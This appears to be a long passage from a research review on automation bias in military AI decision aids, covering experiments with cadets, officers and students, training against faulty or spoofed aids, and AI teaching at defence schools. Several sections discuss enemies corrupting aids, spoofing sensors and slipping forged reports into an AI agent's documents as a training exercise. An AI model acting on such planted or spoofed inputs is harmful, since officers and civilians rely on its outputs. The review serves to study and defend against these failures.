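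The plan left open whether personnel would defer to the AI because it seemed objective or rely more on human analysts. In the experiments, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal scholars for assuming without evidence that officers will approve an AI's targets without scrutiny. He also warns against reading too much into a single study.

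The threshold rule doesn't explain why the gap between the two sources widened, because it calls for stronger evidence before a strike that could kill many civilians whether the intelligence comes from a human or an AI. Participants may have thought the AI was less likely to be right, or expected more blame for a disaster that began with a machine's advice. The Haifa project plan listed worries about accountability as one reason personnel might prefer human analysts. Officers with this worry would be doing the opposite of those who follow an aid so that they can blame it.

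The preference for human sources also isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose 60 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, whether a human analyst or an AI proposes them. If officers approve 80 when the analyst proposes them and 70 when the AI does, they are more suspicious of the AI but still approve at least ten of its strikes that they should have refused. Their extra caution may even have improved their decisions. A difference in approval rates can show which source people prefer, but to find out whether they rely on an AI too much or too little, researchers also need to know which of its recommendations were right.

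The setting may have made participants more cautious. They knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and their military had faced heavy criticism over AI targeting in Gaza, including claims that officers approved targets within seconds. Their answers may show how they believe an officer should decide, which could differ from how they would decide at the end of a long shift.

### Australian trainee officers and labelled videos

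Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission with a weapon controlled remotely from a shelter 500 metres away. The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, aimed with a mouse and clicked to fire. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

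In one set of clips, a person in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past holding a gun or a phone. The researchers added boxes and labels to some clips to imitate software that recognises objects. Of all the scenarios, a third had correct labels, a third had incorrect labels and a third had none. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the laws of war.

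The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to ignore the labels.

The published coefficients, if read as a standard logit model, imply that trainees made the correct decision about 95% of the time in the phone-or-gun clips, so the labels had little room to help. In the sharper cabin clips, trainees were right about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. A label that correctly identified the camera could have helped them. If they ignored the labels because they trusted their eyes, that trust was often misplaced.

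With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The estimated effect of correct labels in those cabin clips was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.4 on the model's scale. That is about ten percentage points in either direction for a decision trainees would otherwise get right half the time. The margin was nearly twice as wide for the phone-or-gun clips. The experiment is good evidence that the labels didn't dominate the trainees' decisions, but weaker evidence that they had no influence.

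### What officers say they trust

Researchers have also surveyed officers about what kind of AI they would be willing to trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate the officers from whom the services choose their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a powerful enemy and rated their trust in the technology. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed. *Trust but Verify*, a shorter account of the survey from the Modern War Institute, reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

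Civilian deaths affected trust most. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower when the technology caused the most civilian deaths than when it caused two or fewer. Trust was 0.11 higher at the highest level of precision than at the lowest. It was 0.09 lower with full autonomy than with control shared between human and machine, and about 0.09 higher with international regulation than without it. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. These preferences fit the Israeli results, in which the gap between human and AI sources was larger when a strike threatened more civilians.

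Officers may support an AI system without trusting it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies ...* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a related experiment at the same two colleges. Officers read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, while a comparison group read a description without these details. The gap between support and trust was clearest for battlefield AI under machine oversight. Officers supported it about 6.5% more than the comparison group supported AI in general, but they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their preferences.

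A commander's support for an aid is therefore weak evidence of how the commander will use its advice. Someone who backs an aid because the enemy may have one, but doubts that it works, might check everything it produces or, under pressure to keep up, approve its advice without believing it. Neither survey can show which would happen, because the officers never used an aid.

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey of AI descriptions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. This greater trust may not make cadets easier to mislead. In the West Point experiment, cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on general trust in AI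 (0.61 against 0.59) but followed wrong advice less than half as often. A person's trust in AI did not predict these errors in the experiment's model.

### Stated confidence and explanations

Armies can tell officers how well an aid has been tested, or show them the reasons for its advice. The experiments suggest that both can change how much people rely on an aid, but give no evidence that either helps people detect its mistakes.

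In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, and it had little effect on people with below-average trust in AI. The young civilians in the West Point comparison also hardly responded to testing, switching 11.7% of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 11.4% after advice from one still in testing. The cadets did respond, switching 8.5% and 4.6% of the time respectively (all four figures come from the paper's text). Their responses to an AI and to a human analyst did not differ significantly.

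Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, and ordinarily it would be, because an aid that has passed extensive tests deserves more weight. In the experiment, though, the "extensively tested" source was wrong as often as the other, and the cadets had no way of knowing this. An officer would be in the same position if an enemy introduced a new kind of decoy after the aid was tested.

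The researchers varied a sentence they had written about testing, although Defense One wrote that cadets looked at the tool's "own confidence indicators". Many aids attach a confidence score to each label, and the cadets' response to that sentence doesn't show how they would treat such a score. The difference matters because a score can stay high when the sensor changes, as in the Air Force test, whereas testers can at least state in a report which sensor and viewing angle they used.

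The Israeli experiments provide the main evidence on explanations. "Explainable AI" features show users some of the basis for a recommendation. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), these features reduced algorithm aversion and led users to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky describes a larger effect, in which more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources.

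The extra detail may have let participants judge the evidence for themselves, so that its source mattered less, or it may have made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right. To find out which, researchers would have to attach equally detailed explanations to good and bad recommendations, then see whether participants became better at telling them apart. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that encouraged people to verify the output independently worked better.

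An explanation can also accurately describe an aid's reasoning when an enemy has fooled the aid. Suppose an aid recommends striking a building because of three intercepted calls and a drone image, but the enemy staged the calls. The explanation correctly lists this evidence, and the officer may find it convincing. The explanation can still help an officer who treats it as a list of things to check. Three calls from one phone, for example, are much easier to fake than a call, an image and a report from a patrol.

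Warnings might have the opposite effect to explanations and reduce reliance. Dobos and colleagues told their trainees that the labels could be inaccurate or misleading, and they think this may be one reason the labels had no effect. Such a general warning could make people ignore correct labels as well as incorrect ones. The experiment can't confirm this, because every trainee received the warning.

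### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What they could judge for themselves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | A partly covered aircraft | Reliance highest among people with a moderate AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets, 702 civilians | A partly covered aircraft, with a guide | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
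| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence about a proposed target | Fewer approvals when the source was an AI |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Video of the person they might shoot | No detectable effect of labels |

Much of the difference probably comes from how much of the scene participants could see for themselves. The Australian trainees watched the person they might shoot, and the aid only added a word to what they could already see. In the aircraft test, people relied on advice more when the picture hid a feature they needed. The Israeli participants had to judge intelligence that someone or something else had produced, so its source mattered more. An officer using a targeting aid may face any of these situations in one shift, with a clear image of one target and only a summary for another.

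In the aircraft test, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had to change their minds to follow it. On a targeting display, the labelled box is usually already on the image when the officer first looks, so the officer may never form a separate opinion. The cadets' 8.3% could therefore understate how often officers would accept a wrong label on such a display. The aircraft test suggests a simple safeguard, which is to have officers record a judgement before the software shows its own, though the experiment didn't compare the two orders.

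Participants also had different consequences in mind. Misidentifying an aircraft in the survey harmed nobody, and the survey didn't ask people to imagine deaths. The Israeli and US War College participants had to consider civilian deaths, and both groups became more reluctant as the expected deaths increased. This suggests that military personnel could be very cautious about strikes but much less so about supply forecasts or sorting routine reports, where errors seem less serious.

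Above all, the aids in the two experiments with known errors were too inaccurate to make people complacent. The advice in the aircraft test and the labels in the Australian scenarios were each wrong about half the time. A trainee who saw a phone labelled as a gun in one clip had good reason to ignore the label in the next. These experiments show that officers in training can resist a poor aid over a short session, but not what they would do after a month with an aid that had been right every day.

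The sessions were short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, and the Australian clips ran for about four minutes in total. The aircraft test put people under time pressure for their first answer, but no experiment reproduced an operations room at night with several feeds, a tired staff and a commander waiting for a decision. The participants also decided alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could issue procedures that tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. The errors would then come from the organisation, even if each officer's own trust matched the AI's accuracy.

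The experiments also don't test omission errors, in which a person overlooks something the AI failed to mention. An enemy that relies on camouflage is trying to cause these errors. Participants in the aircraft test could change an answer only after receiving advice, so they had no opportunity to make one. The unlabelled Australian clips don't test for them either, because a display with no labels differs from one that marks four vehicles and misses a fifth. Tasks that involve approving or refusing a proposed strike can't reveal omission errors because the aid has already found the target.

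### Wrong advice without an enemy

None of these studies tested people against a deliberate deceiver. In the aircraft test, errors in the advice occurred at random. The Australian researchers wrote the incorrect labels themselves and spread them evenly across the clips. The Israeli experiments, as reported, compared AI with human sources, and no opponent tried to corrupt either one.

An enemy would try to cause errors where the officer can't check the advice, as in the harder rounds that Kahn and colleagues had to leave out of their analysis of wrong advice. It might also change what the officer sees. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a reliable guide, but an enemy could alter a drone's wing tips to match a friendly model, and then both the aid and a careful officer would misidentify it. An enemy might also let the aid perform well for weeks before interfering with it.

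Lushenko's surveys came closest to raising the issue, because they asked officers to imagine a war with a capable opponent. One officer trusted a technology less if China had also adopted it, reasoning that the Chinese "may have adopted counters to it". Across the whole sample, however, trust was about the same whichever country also had the technology. Lushenko's 2023 article quotes a former US Air Force colonel who said that operators find it hard to predict how a system will perform against an adaptive adversary.

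The cadets' error rate of 8.3% therefore applies to random mistakes that a careful person could catch by looking at the picture. No comparable figure exists for officers whose aid is under attack. To produce one, researchers would need to give participants an aid they come to trust, let an opponent decide when and how to corrupt it, and record whether the participants notice.

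## Experiments on training people to catch a wrong or spoofed aid

The comparison of West Point cadets with civilians couldn't show whether training helps people catch an aid's errors, because the training wasn't assigned at random. Psychologists have run experiments with random assignment since the 1990s, mostly with students using simulated cockpits and control panels. Warnings and orders to check the aid did little. Practising with an aid that sometimes failed helped more, but mainly with the kind of failure people had practised on.

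### What people miss when an aid is watching

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that shows what training has to correct. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. The session included 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map were always right.

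On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a warning about cockpit design. But the students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it, because they gained more on the 88 events the aid handled correctly than they lost on the other 12. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong about roughly 20% of events. This estimate is imprecise, partly because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it. Still, it suggests that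 an enemy could corrupt a small part of an aid's advice and leave a staff worse off than if they had no aid.

The students relied on the aid even though they thought it was less accurate than it was. They put its accuracy at about 82%, when it was 94%. The students who made the most errors tended to be those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. Telling people that an aid is fallible may therefore change little, because many already believe it and have stopped watching anyway.

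### Checklists that complete themselves

*Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes an earlier NASA simulation in which twelve two-person airline crews flew the same flights, each with one of three checklists. Four crews had a paper list. Four had an electronic list on which a pilot touched each item and the computer then verified it. The last four had a list that checked the aircraft's systems itself and marked the completed items, so the pilots dealt only with the rest.

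On the final flight, both engines lost power just after take-off, the right one more severely, and a fire warning flashed for nine seconds. The crews had heard about birds near the runway, and another aircraft reported hitting some. They had to work out what had happened and return to land, and all of them landed safely.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, concluded that pilots gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its account of the aircraft instead of on the aircraft's instruments. Michael Hay, a US Army psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, recounts that crews with automated cues followed incorrect cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked less before deciding. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is very uncertain because, with four crews per checklist, one crew's decision changes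 a group's rate by 25 percentage points.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who worked from memory, and they saw the same danger in memorised steps. This matters for military training, which relies heavily on drills. A staff could rehearse "select the box, open the drone feed, approve" until its members followed the checking procedure without the thought that makes a check useful.

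Less talk could also remove a safeguard. Segal argues that pilots learn a lot by watching each other's actions, citing a captain who saw a first officer reach for a radio and found that he had entered the wrong frequency. When software completes a step silently, a colleague has no action to see. Similarly, an analyst in an operations room might no longer ask aloud why a vehicle is parked where it is.

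### Orders, prompts and explanations

Adding a second person doesn't automatically restore the safeguard. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students did a shorter version of the gauge task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants received one of three kinds of training. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. Another group was told that they must verify every instruction. The third received the same order and an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

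The explanation reduced commission errors. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to verify without an explanation and 3.84 for those told only that they could verify. Neither the prompt nor the second crew member made a detectable difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

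Skitka concludes that the order with an explanation worked better than the order alone, but the published figures support this only weakly. Each kind of training had 32 crews, counting people who worked alone as crews, and results varied widely within each group. With that much variation, the gap between the order with an explanation (2.59) and permission to check (3.84) is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between the order with an explanation and the order alone (3.31) could easily be. The order alone may also have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The safer conclusion is that an order with an explanation works better than permission to check, and that people still follow more than two in five wrong instructions.

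The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because an instruction from the aid prompts the user to check, and a trained user may remember to do so. When the aid gives no instruction, nothing prompts a check, so the user has to keep looking at the gauges throughout the session. An officer told to "verify the aid's output" has the same difficulty with a camouflaged launcher that the aid misses, because there is no output to verify.

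The result for pairs may reflect how the experimenters divided the work. Both members were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. A second officer who is busy writing reports may also add little. The experiment didn't test a person whose only job was to look for what the aid had missed.

Another common proposal is to hold people accountable for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this in 1998 on airline pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not they had been told they would be accountable. Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, but the experimenters' announcement did not produce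 that feeling.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether people learn more from experiencing an aid's failures than from hearing about them. Participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which had to keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an aid normally raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings, which each disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

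Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, report an experiment with 23 engineering students. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. At the next session, the experimenters warned all of them that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. For the others, the aid worked perfectly during practice.

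The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to react before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had met missed alarms during practice. The groups were small (apparently 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11), so the true difference could be much smaller or larger, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

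When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the gap had almost disappeared, with 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others failing to react. The warned students had apparently learned from the first real failure what the others had learned in training, and the effect of that training hadn't worn off. This is the best argument for practising failures, since an officer who first learns the lesson in war may lose a ship. Learning from a real failure also depends on finding out about it. In the simulator, an unnoticed fault soon drove the readings out of range, but an officer may never learn that the aid overlooked a launcher that stayed hidden.

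On the last fault, the aid failed in a different way, by giving a wrong diagnosis. The practice made no difference here, and 74% of all the students carried out the wrong repair. It had taught students to distrust the aid when it reported no fault, but not when it gave a diagnosis.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had earlier run the reverse experiment, in which trainees practised with wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. According to Bahner and colleagues, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that the aid could fail, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in the group's 2008 study of this training followed a wrong diagnosis. That was about five of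 the 24 participants, too few to show how many errors the practice had prevented.

A larger experiment provides that evidence. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on a similar simulator, after warning all of them to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave both groups five or 20 correct diagnoses, over 30 minutes or two hours, before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one.

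The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. Over the two-hour sessions, students who had experienced the early failure looked at 97% of the data they needed to verify each diagnosis, and the others looked at 92%. The gap didn't narrow, even though the first group's trust in the aid gradually recovered. That is encouraging, because an enemy might let an aid perform well for a while after an attack to lull its users. But an enemy could easily wait longer than two hours, and none of these experiments tested people again days or months later.

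| What researchers changed | Following wrong advice | Missing what the aid missed |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| A "Verify" prompt | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| An order to verify | No clear change | No detectable change |
| The order plus an explanation of both errors | Fell from 64% to 43% of wrong instructions | No detectable change |
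| Practice with missed alarms | No change | Fell from 80% to 18% of people at the first failure |
| One early wrong diagnosis | Fell from 20% to 5% of people | Not tested |

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people in these experiments still made errors after every kind of training. Training did help, but the benefit was narrow, which matters more for an officer course. Practice with false labels might prepare officers for decoys but not for camouflage, so a course would have to cover both, and it still couldn't anticipate every failure an enemy might cause.

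### Looking without seeing

Practice that teaches people to open the right data may not teach them to think about it. In the first of two experiments in their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues gave students one of three versions of the life-support aid, which eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen students followed that diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The data weren't too hard to interpret, since 93% of students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

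Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid. Students who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues think that the students who missed it kept up the routine of checking but stopped paying attention to what they saw.

Reichenbach and colleagues looked for the same thing by stopping the simulation after the final wrong diagnosis and asking participants what they had seen. Of the 11 people who followed the diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the necessary data. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have taken it in properly. The numbers are small, but they match the earlier result.

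An army that measures checking by clicks would therefore count some of the worst checks as good ones. A log might show that an officer opened the drone feed before approving every target, even though the officer looked at the feed and never noticed that the "launcher" had no wheels. Before trainees open the feed, an instructor could ask them to say what they expect to see, and then have them describe what is there. The Berlin experiments tested neither this nor having people record their own judgement before the aid gives its advice.

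Asking officers afterwards may not reveal the problem either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that hadn't been there. An officer who struck a decoy might sincerely recall a heat signature that the sensor never showed. Instructors need a screen recording to check the officer's account against.

Manzey and colleagues' first experiment is also relevant to how well officers work after they abandon an aid. Participants managed faults by hand at the start, used an aid for three blocks, then went back to working by hand. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions got better at stabilising the system manually, but those whose aid had carried out the repairs didn't show a comparable improvement. All of them could still diagnose faults. If this holds for staff work, reviewing an aid's work won't keep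 up officers' skills at the tasks it normally performs for them, such as matching weapons to targets, so they should rehearse those tasks without it.

### When the instruments are spoofed

All of these experiments gave people a reliable way to catch the aid's errors. The gauges in Skitka's experiments were always accurate and the students knew it, and the data in the Berlin simulator always contradicted a wrong diagnosis. Checking the raw data is enough in these conditions, but it fails against an enemy who spoofs the sensor itself.

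Training with perfect instruments could make this worse by teaching officers to treat a sensor reading as conclusive. Suppose an enemy feeds a drone false satellite-navigation signals, so that it reports a position 20 kilometres from its true one. The aid, the map and the navigation display will all show the same wrong place. The operator could discover the error by comparing the drone's camera picture with the terrain on the map, because the enemy would need a separate deception to change the camera picture. Officers need to practise choosing an independent source, which the experiments on students never required.

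A trial of such training would have to count false alarms as well as detections, because the detection rate alone would not show whether the training was worthwhile. In a hypothetical example, an enemy spoofs 20 of 1,000 drone flights. Before training, operators detect half of the attacks and abandon 2% of the unspoofed flights. After training, they detect 80% of the attacks but abandon 10% of the unspoofed flights. They save six more drones but abandon about 78 more unspoofed flights, so the training is worthwhile only if losing a drone to spoofing is at least 13 times as bad as abandoning an unspoofed flight.

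The Berlin experiments and Skitka's crew experiment can't settle this for aids in general, because they didn't measure how often trained people rejected correct advice. They give only indirect evidence of the training's drawbacks. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who had practised with missed alarms looked at about a third more information per minute while the aid was working properly. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference in the time people took to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the extra checking there apparently took little extra time. But extra checking is different from wrongly overriding an aid, and training that makes an officer suspicious might lead to both.

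Detection delay needs its own measure. Bahner and colleagues counted a missed alarm as an error only if the student hadn't reacted before conditions became extreme. For a drone, the comparable limit might be the moment it crosses a border or runs too low on fuel to return. An operator who identifies the spoofing a minute after that has detected it too late to save the drone.

### From students to officers

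An army can't apply the error rates from these experiments to its own officers, because the participants were mostly students who had known the task for a few hours and the automation followed fixed rules. Officers know more about their work, which ought to help them recognise advice that makes no sense. But expertise isn't complete protection, since the airline pilots in the simulator studies also relied on automated cues when they should have checked.

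Errors could also be harder to catch with present aids than with those in the experiments. A student in Berlin could fully verify most diagnoses by looking at two to four readings. An officer who receives a course of action from a language model has no short list of readings to check, and the model may have drawn on hundreds of reports. Manzey and colleagues found that people checked less completely when they had to intervene in the system and watch its response, especially if they had the most automated aid. This suggests that training would help least with the advice that takes the most work to check.

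The frequency of failures is another obstacle. The aid failed on two of ten faults for Bahner and colleagues' trainees, and on the first fault for some of Reichenbach and colleagues' students. An officer may use a good aid for weeks without seeing a comparable error. Instructors can make failures more common in training, but officers might then dismiss them as part of the exercise. The experiments also gave participants no outside sign of when the aid was likely to fail, so they can't show whether training could teach officers to check more only when deception is likely.

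The finding most likely to apply to officers supervising AI aids is that people learn to distrust one function of an aid without distrusting the others. This happened with both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, and it doesn't depend on how the software works. General warnings will probably have little effect on officers too, since the students and pilots who were warned didn't lack information about the aid.

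Hay argues that the Army can't assume civilian results apply in battle, and should run its own experiments at its combat training centres. He proposes varying fatigue, stress, tempo and how an AI presents its advice, such as with confidence scores, ranked lists or colour codes. Such a trial could also compare two kinds of training, by briefing half of the staffs on AI errors and having the other half practise with an aid that an opposing team corrupts. Both groups would then face an attack that neither had practised, once within days and again after several months.

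## What defence schools teach about AI advice

The experiments on students suggest that people learn to catch an aid's errors by practising with one that fails, and that warnings alone do little. Defence schools have mostly begun by teaching how AI works and how to use it for planning and coursework. Their rules mainly concern generative AI, which produces text or images on request, so students learn to look for invented facts and false citations. Unlike a student checking a citation in a library, an officer checking an aid's label against a drone feed may be looking at something the enemy arranged to deceive them.

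Most of this teaching is new. Williams (2020), in *A DOD Education Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, found no specific plans to include AI in US officers' professional education. Congress had just ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy covering nine topics. These included AI design, coding, ethics, bias and the technology's weaknesses, but enemy deception was not a separate topic.

Williams also adapted a national commission's model of who needs to know what about AI. The model put intelligence analysts and F-35 pilots among the "end users", whose listed skill was using systems and apps. Among people without technical jobs, it listed knowledge of how AI fails only for tactical leaders, such as battalion commanders. Under this model, the analyst who reviews an aid's labels would need less of this knowledge than the commander who receives them. However, the commission separately recommended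 that many or most end users learn AI's limitations.

### The service academies

West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the academy's AI education as a "structured, progressive pathway". Starting with the class of 2029, all first-year cadets take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. In a later core course, CY305, they use generative AI in projects on new forms of warfare. Cadets who aren't majoring in engineering can add three courses on programming, data engineering and building AI models, and there is also a minor in AI. The optional data engineering course may be the most useful for supervising a decision aid, because cadets learn to validate data before a model uses it.

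Professors decide when cadets work without AI and must state the terms in each syllabus, according to the United States Military Academy Library's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. West Point suggests leaving AI out of courses that develop critical thinking and individual expression, while professors in other courses may encourage cadets to use it fully for revising and presenting their work. Cadets must check the facts and sources AI gives them and cite its use, according to West Point's (2025) summary of the rules.

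The published pathway doesn't mention grading a cadet's decision to accept or override AI advice. One of the priorities of West Point's AI task force is to define what graduates should know and be able to do, so the academy has begun teaching before deciding this.

West Point's *Annual Intellectual Theme* describes another effort, a year of discussion and research in 2024–25 called "The Human and the Machine". Defense One credited this and other efforts with the cadets' low rate of automation bias. The cadets took the test in May 2025, near the end of that academic year, but the study had no results from before the theme began. They had entered West Point before AI105 became compulsory for new cadets, so their results aren't evidence that the new requirement works.

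The US Air Force Academy defines seven levels of permitted AI use. At Level 0, cadets may not use AI. At Level 1, they may use it to summarise notes or clarify a reading. At Level 2, the default in one course that follows the Academy's *AI Usage Policy*, they may use it to generate ideas. Cadets therefore have clear limits, but officers in a headquarters under attack have to choose the level themselves and change it as conditions change.

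### The Army's staff college

The US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, teaches mid-career officers to plan for brigades and larger formations. Two of its instructors, Edward Olson and John Yanikov, describe their approach in *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). They want students to learn doctrine and the planning process before they speed it up with AI. They compare AI to an inexperienced planner who can do outsized damage if nobody checks the work. In practice, instructors introduce AI tools early in the year, while students are still learning doctrine and the planning process.

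Students first discuss what AI might do, then match simple AI skills to particular planning steps. By the final exercises, they build their own agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task) and choose the documents the agents draw on. Their projects have covered medical support, planning timelines and electromagnetic threats. One agent mapped how an enemy's capabilities depended on one another, to help planners find weak points.

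Olson and Yanikov want students to understand these tools well enough to notice "drift" and "hallucination" (made-up output). Building an agent should help, since students know which documents went into it. But at their next post, they may supervise an aid that somebody else built, using feeds they didn't choose. The article doesn't describe any exercise in which instructors corrupt an agent's documents, or say that students are graded on whether they accept or override its output. As a simple exercise, an instructor could slip a forged intelligence report into an agent's folder and record which students notice.

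The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (2026) reports that the college ran a new elective in April 2026 on how AI models are built and trained, after instructors had seen very uneven skill among students. Because the course is optional, it may miss the officers who need it most. Students can also experiment with unclassified material without having their results attributed to them (Field Artillery Professional Bulletin, 2026). This makes it safer to try things and fail, but unattributed results can't show which officers trust AI too much.

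The college has also used an AI agent in a wargame, and its School of Advanced Military Studies plans to add AI to a practical exercise on operational warfare, according to Yandura's *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education*.

### Marine Corps University and the war colleges

Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy signed on 1 June, permits AI in all settings unless faculty restrict it in exceptional cases. Instructors who restrict it must explain in writing which intellectual or warfighting skill the restriction builds. The policy says such skills matter because leaders may have to operate where AI is "unavailable or compromised". Instructors may also ban AI from exams that measure individual knowledge.

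Taking the tool away prepares students to work when AI is unavailable, but to prepare for AI that an enemy has compromised, they would need to keep using it while an instructor corrupted its inputs. The policy also makes practice without AI harder to arrange than practice with it, because instructors have to write a justification only if they want students to plan on a paper map. This reflects the Pentagon's AI strategy, which the policy quotes as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

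Students must evaluate AI output and answer for everything they submit, and they may not use AI to replace their own analysis. The experiment on airline pilots' accountability suggests that responsibility alone may not make students check the output. Deducting marks for a false citation might work better than telling students they are responsible, because they experience the consequence.

The war colleges teach more senior officers. The U.S. Naval War College (2026) held lectures and workshops on AI for incoming students on 30 July and for its faculty the next day. Its president, Rear Admiral Darryl Walker, said AI can provide "crystal clear battlespace awareness", but an enemy using decoys would want a false picture to look clear.

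A commentary published by the Army War College is more cautious. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) examined Donovan, a generative AI system for military users, and found that it lacked computational and geospatial reasoning, the ability to work with numbers, places and distances. A specific weakness like this is easier to teach than general caution. Students could learn, for example, to check the distances and march times first in a plan from such a system.

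Small Wars Journal reported in April 2026 that the Army War College had tested four AI systems on its own capstone exam and that all four passed. If students can use AI on such an exam, a pass no longer shows that they did the thinking. It also doesn't show whether they supervised the AI well, because a good answer gets the same mark whether the student improved the AI's draft or copied it.

### Arguments from Europe and Australia

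In *AI‑Driven Simulation For Officer Training*, a European Defence Horizon Journal article, Katsarov (2026) argues that academies rely too much on theory and scripted exercises, and that cadets get few chances to make decisions under uncertainty or see the results. Existing simulators often have fixed scenarios, which can teach trainees to follow procedure instead of using their judgement. Katsarov proposes simulators that use AI to model an enemy and adapt the scenario to what the trainee does.

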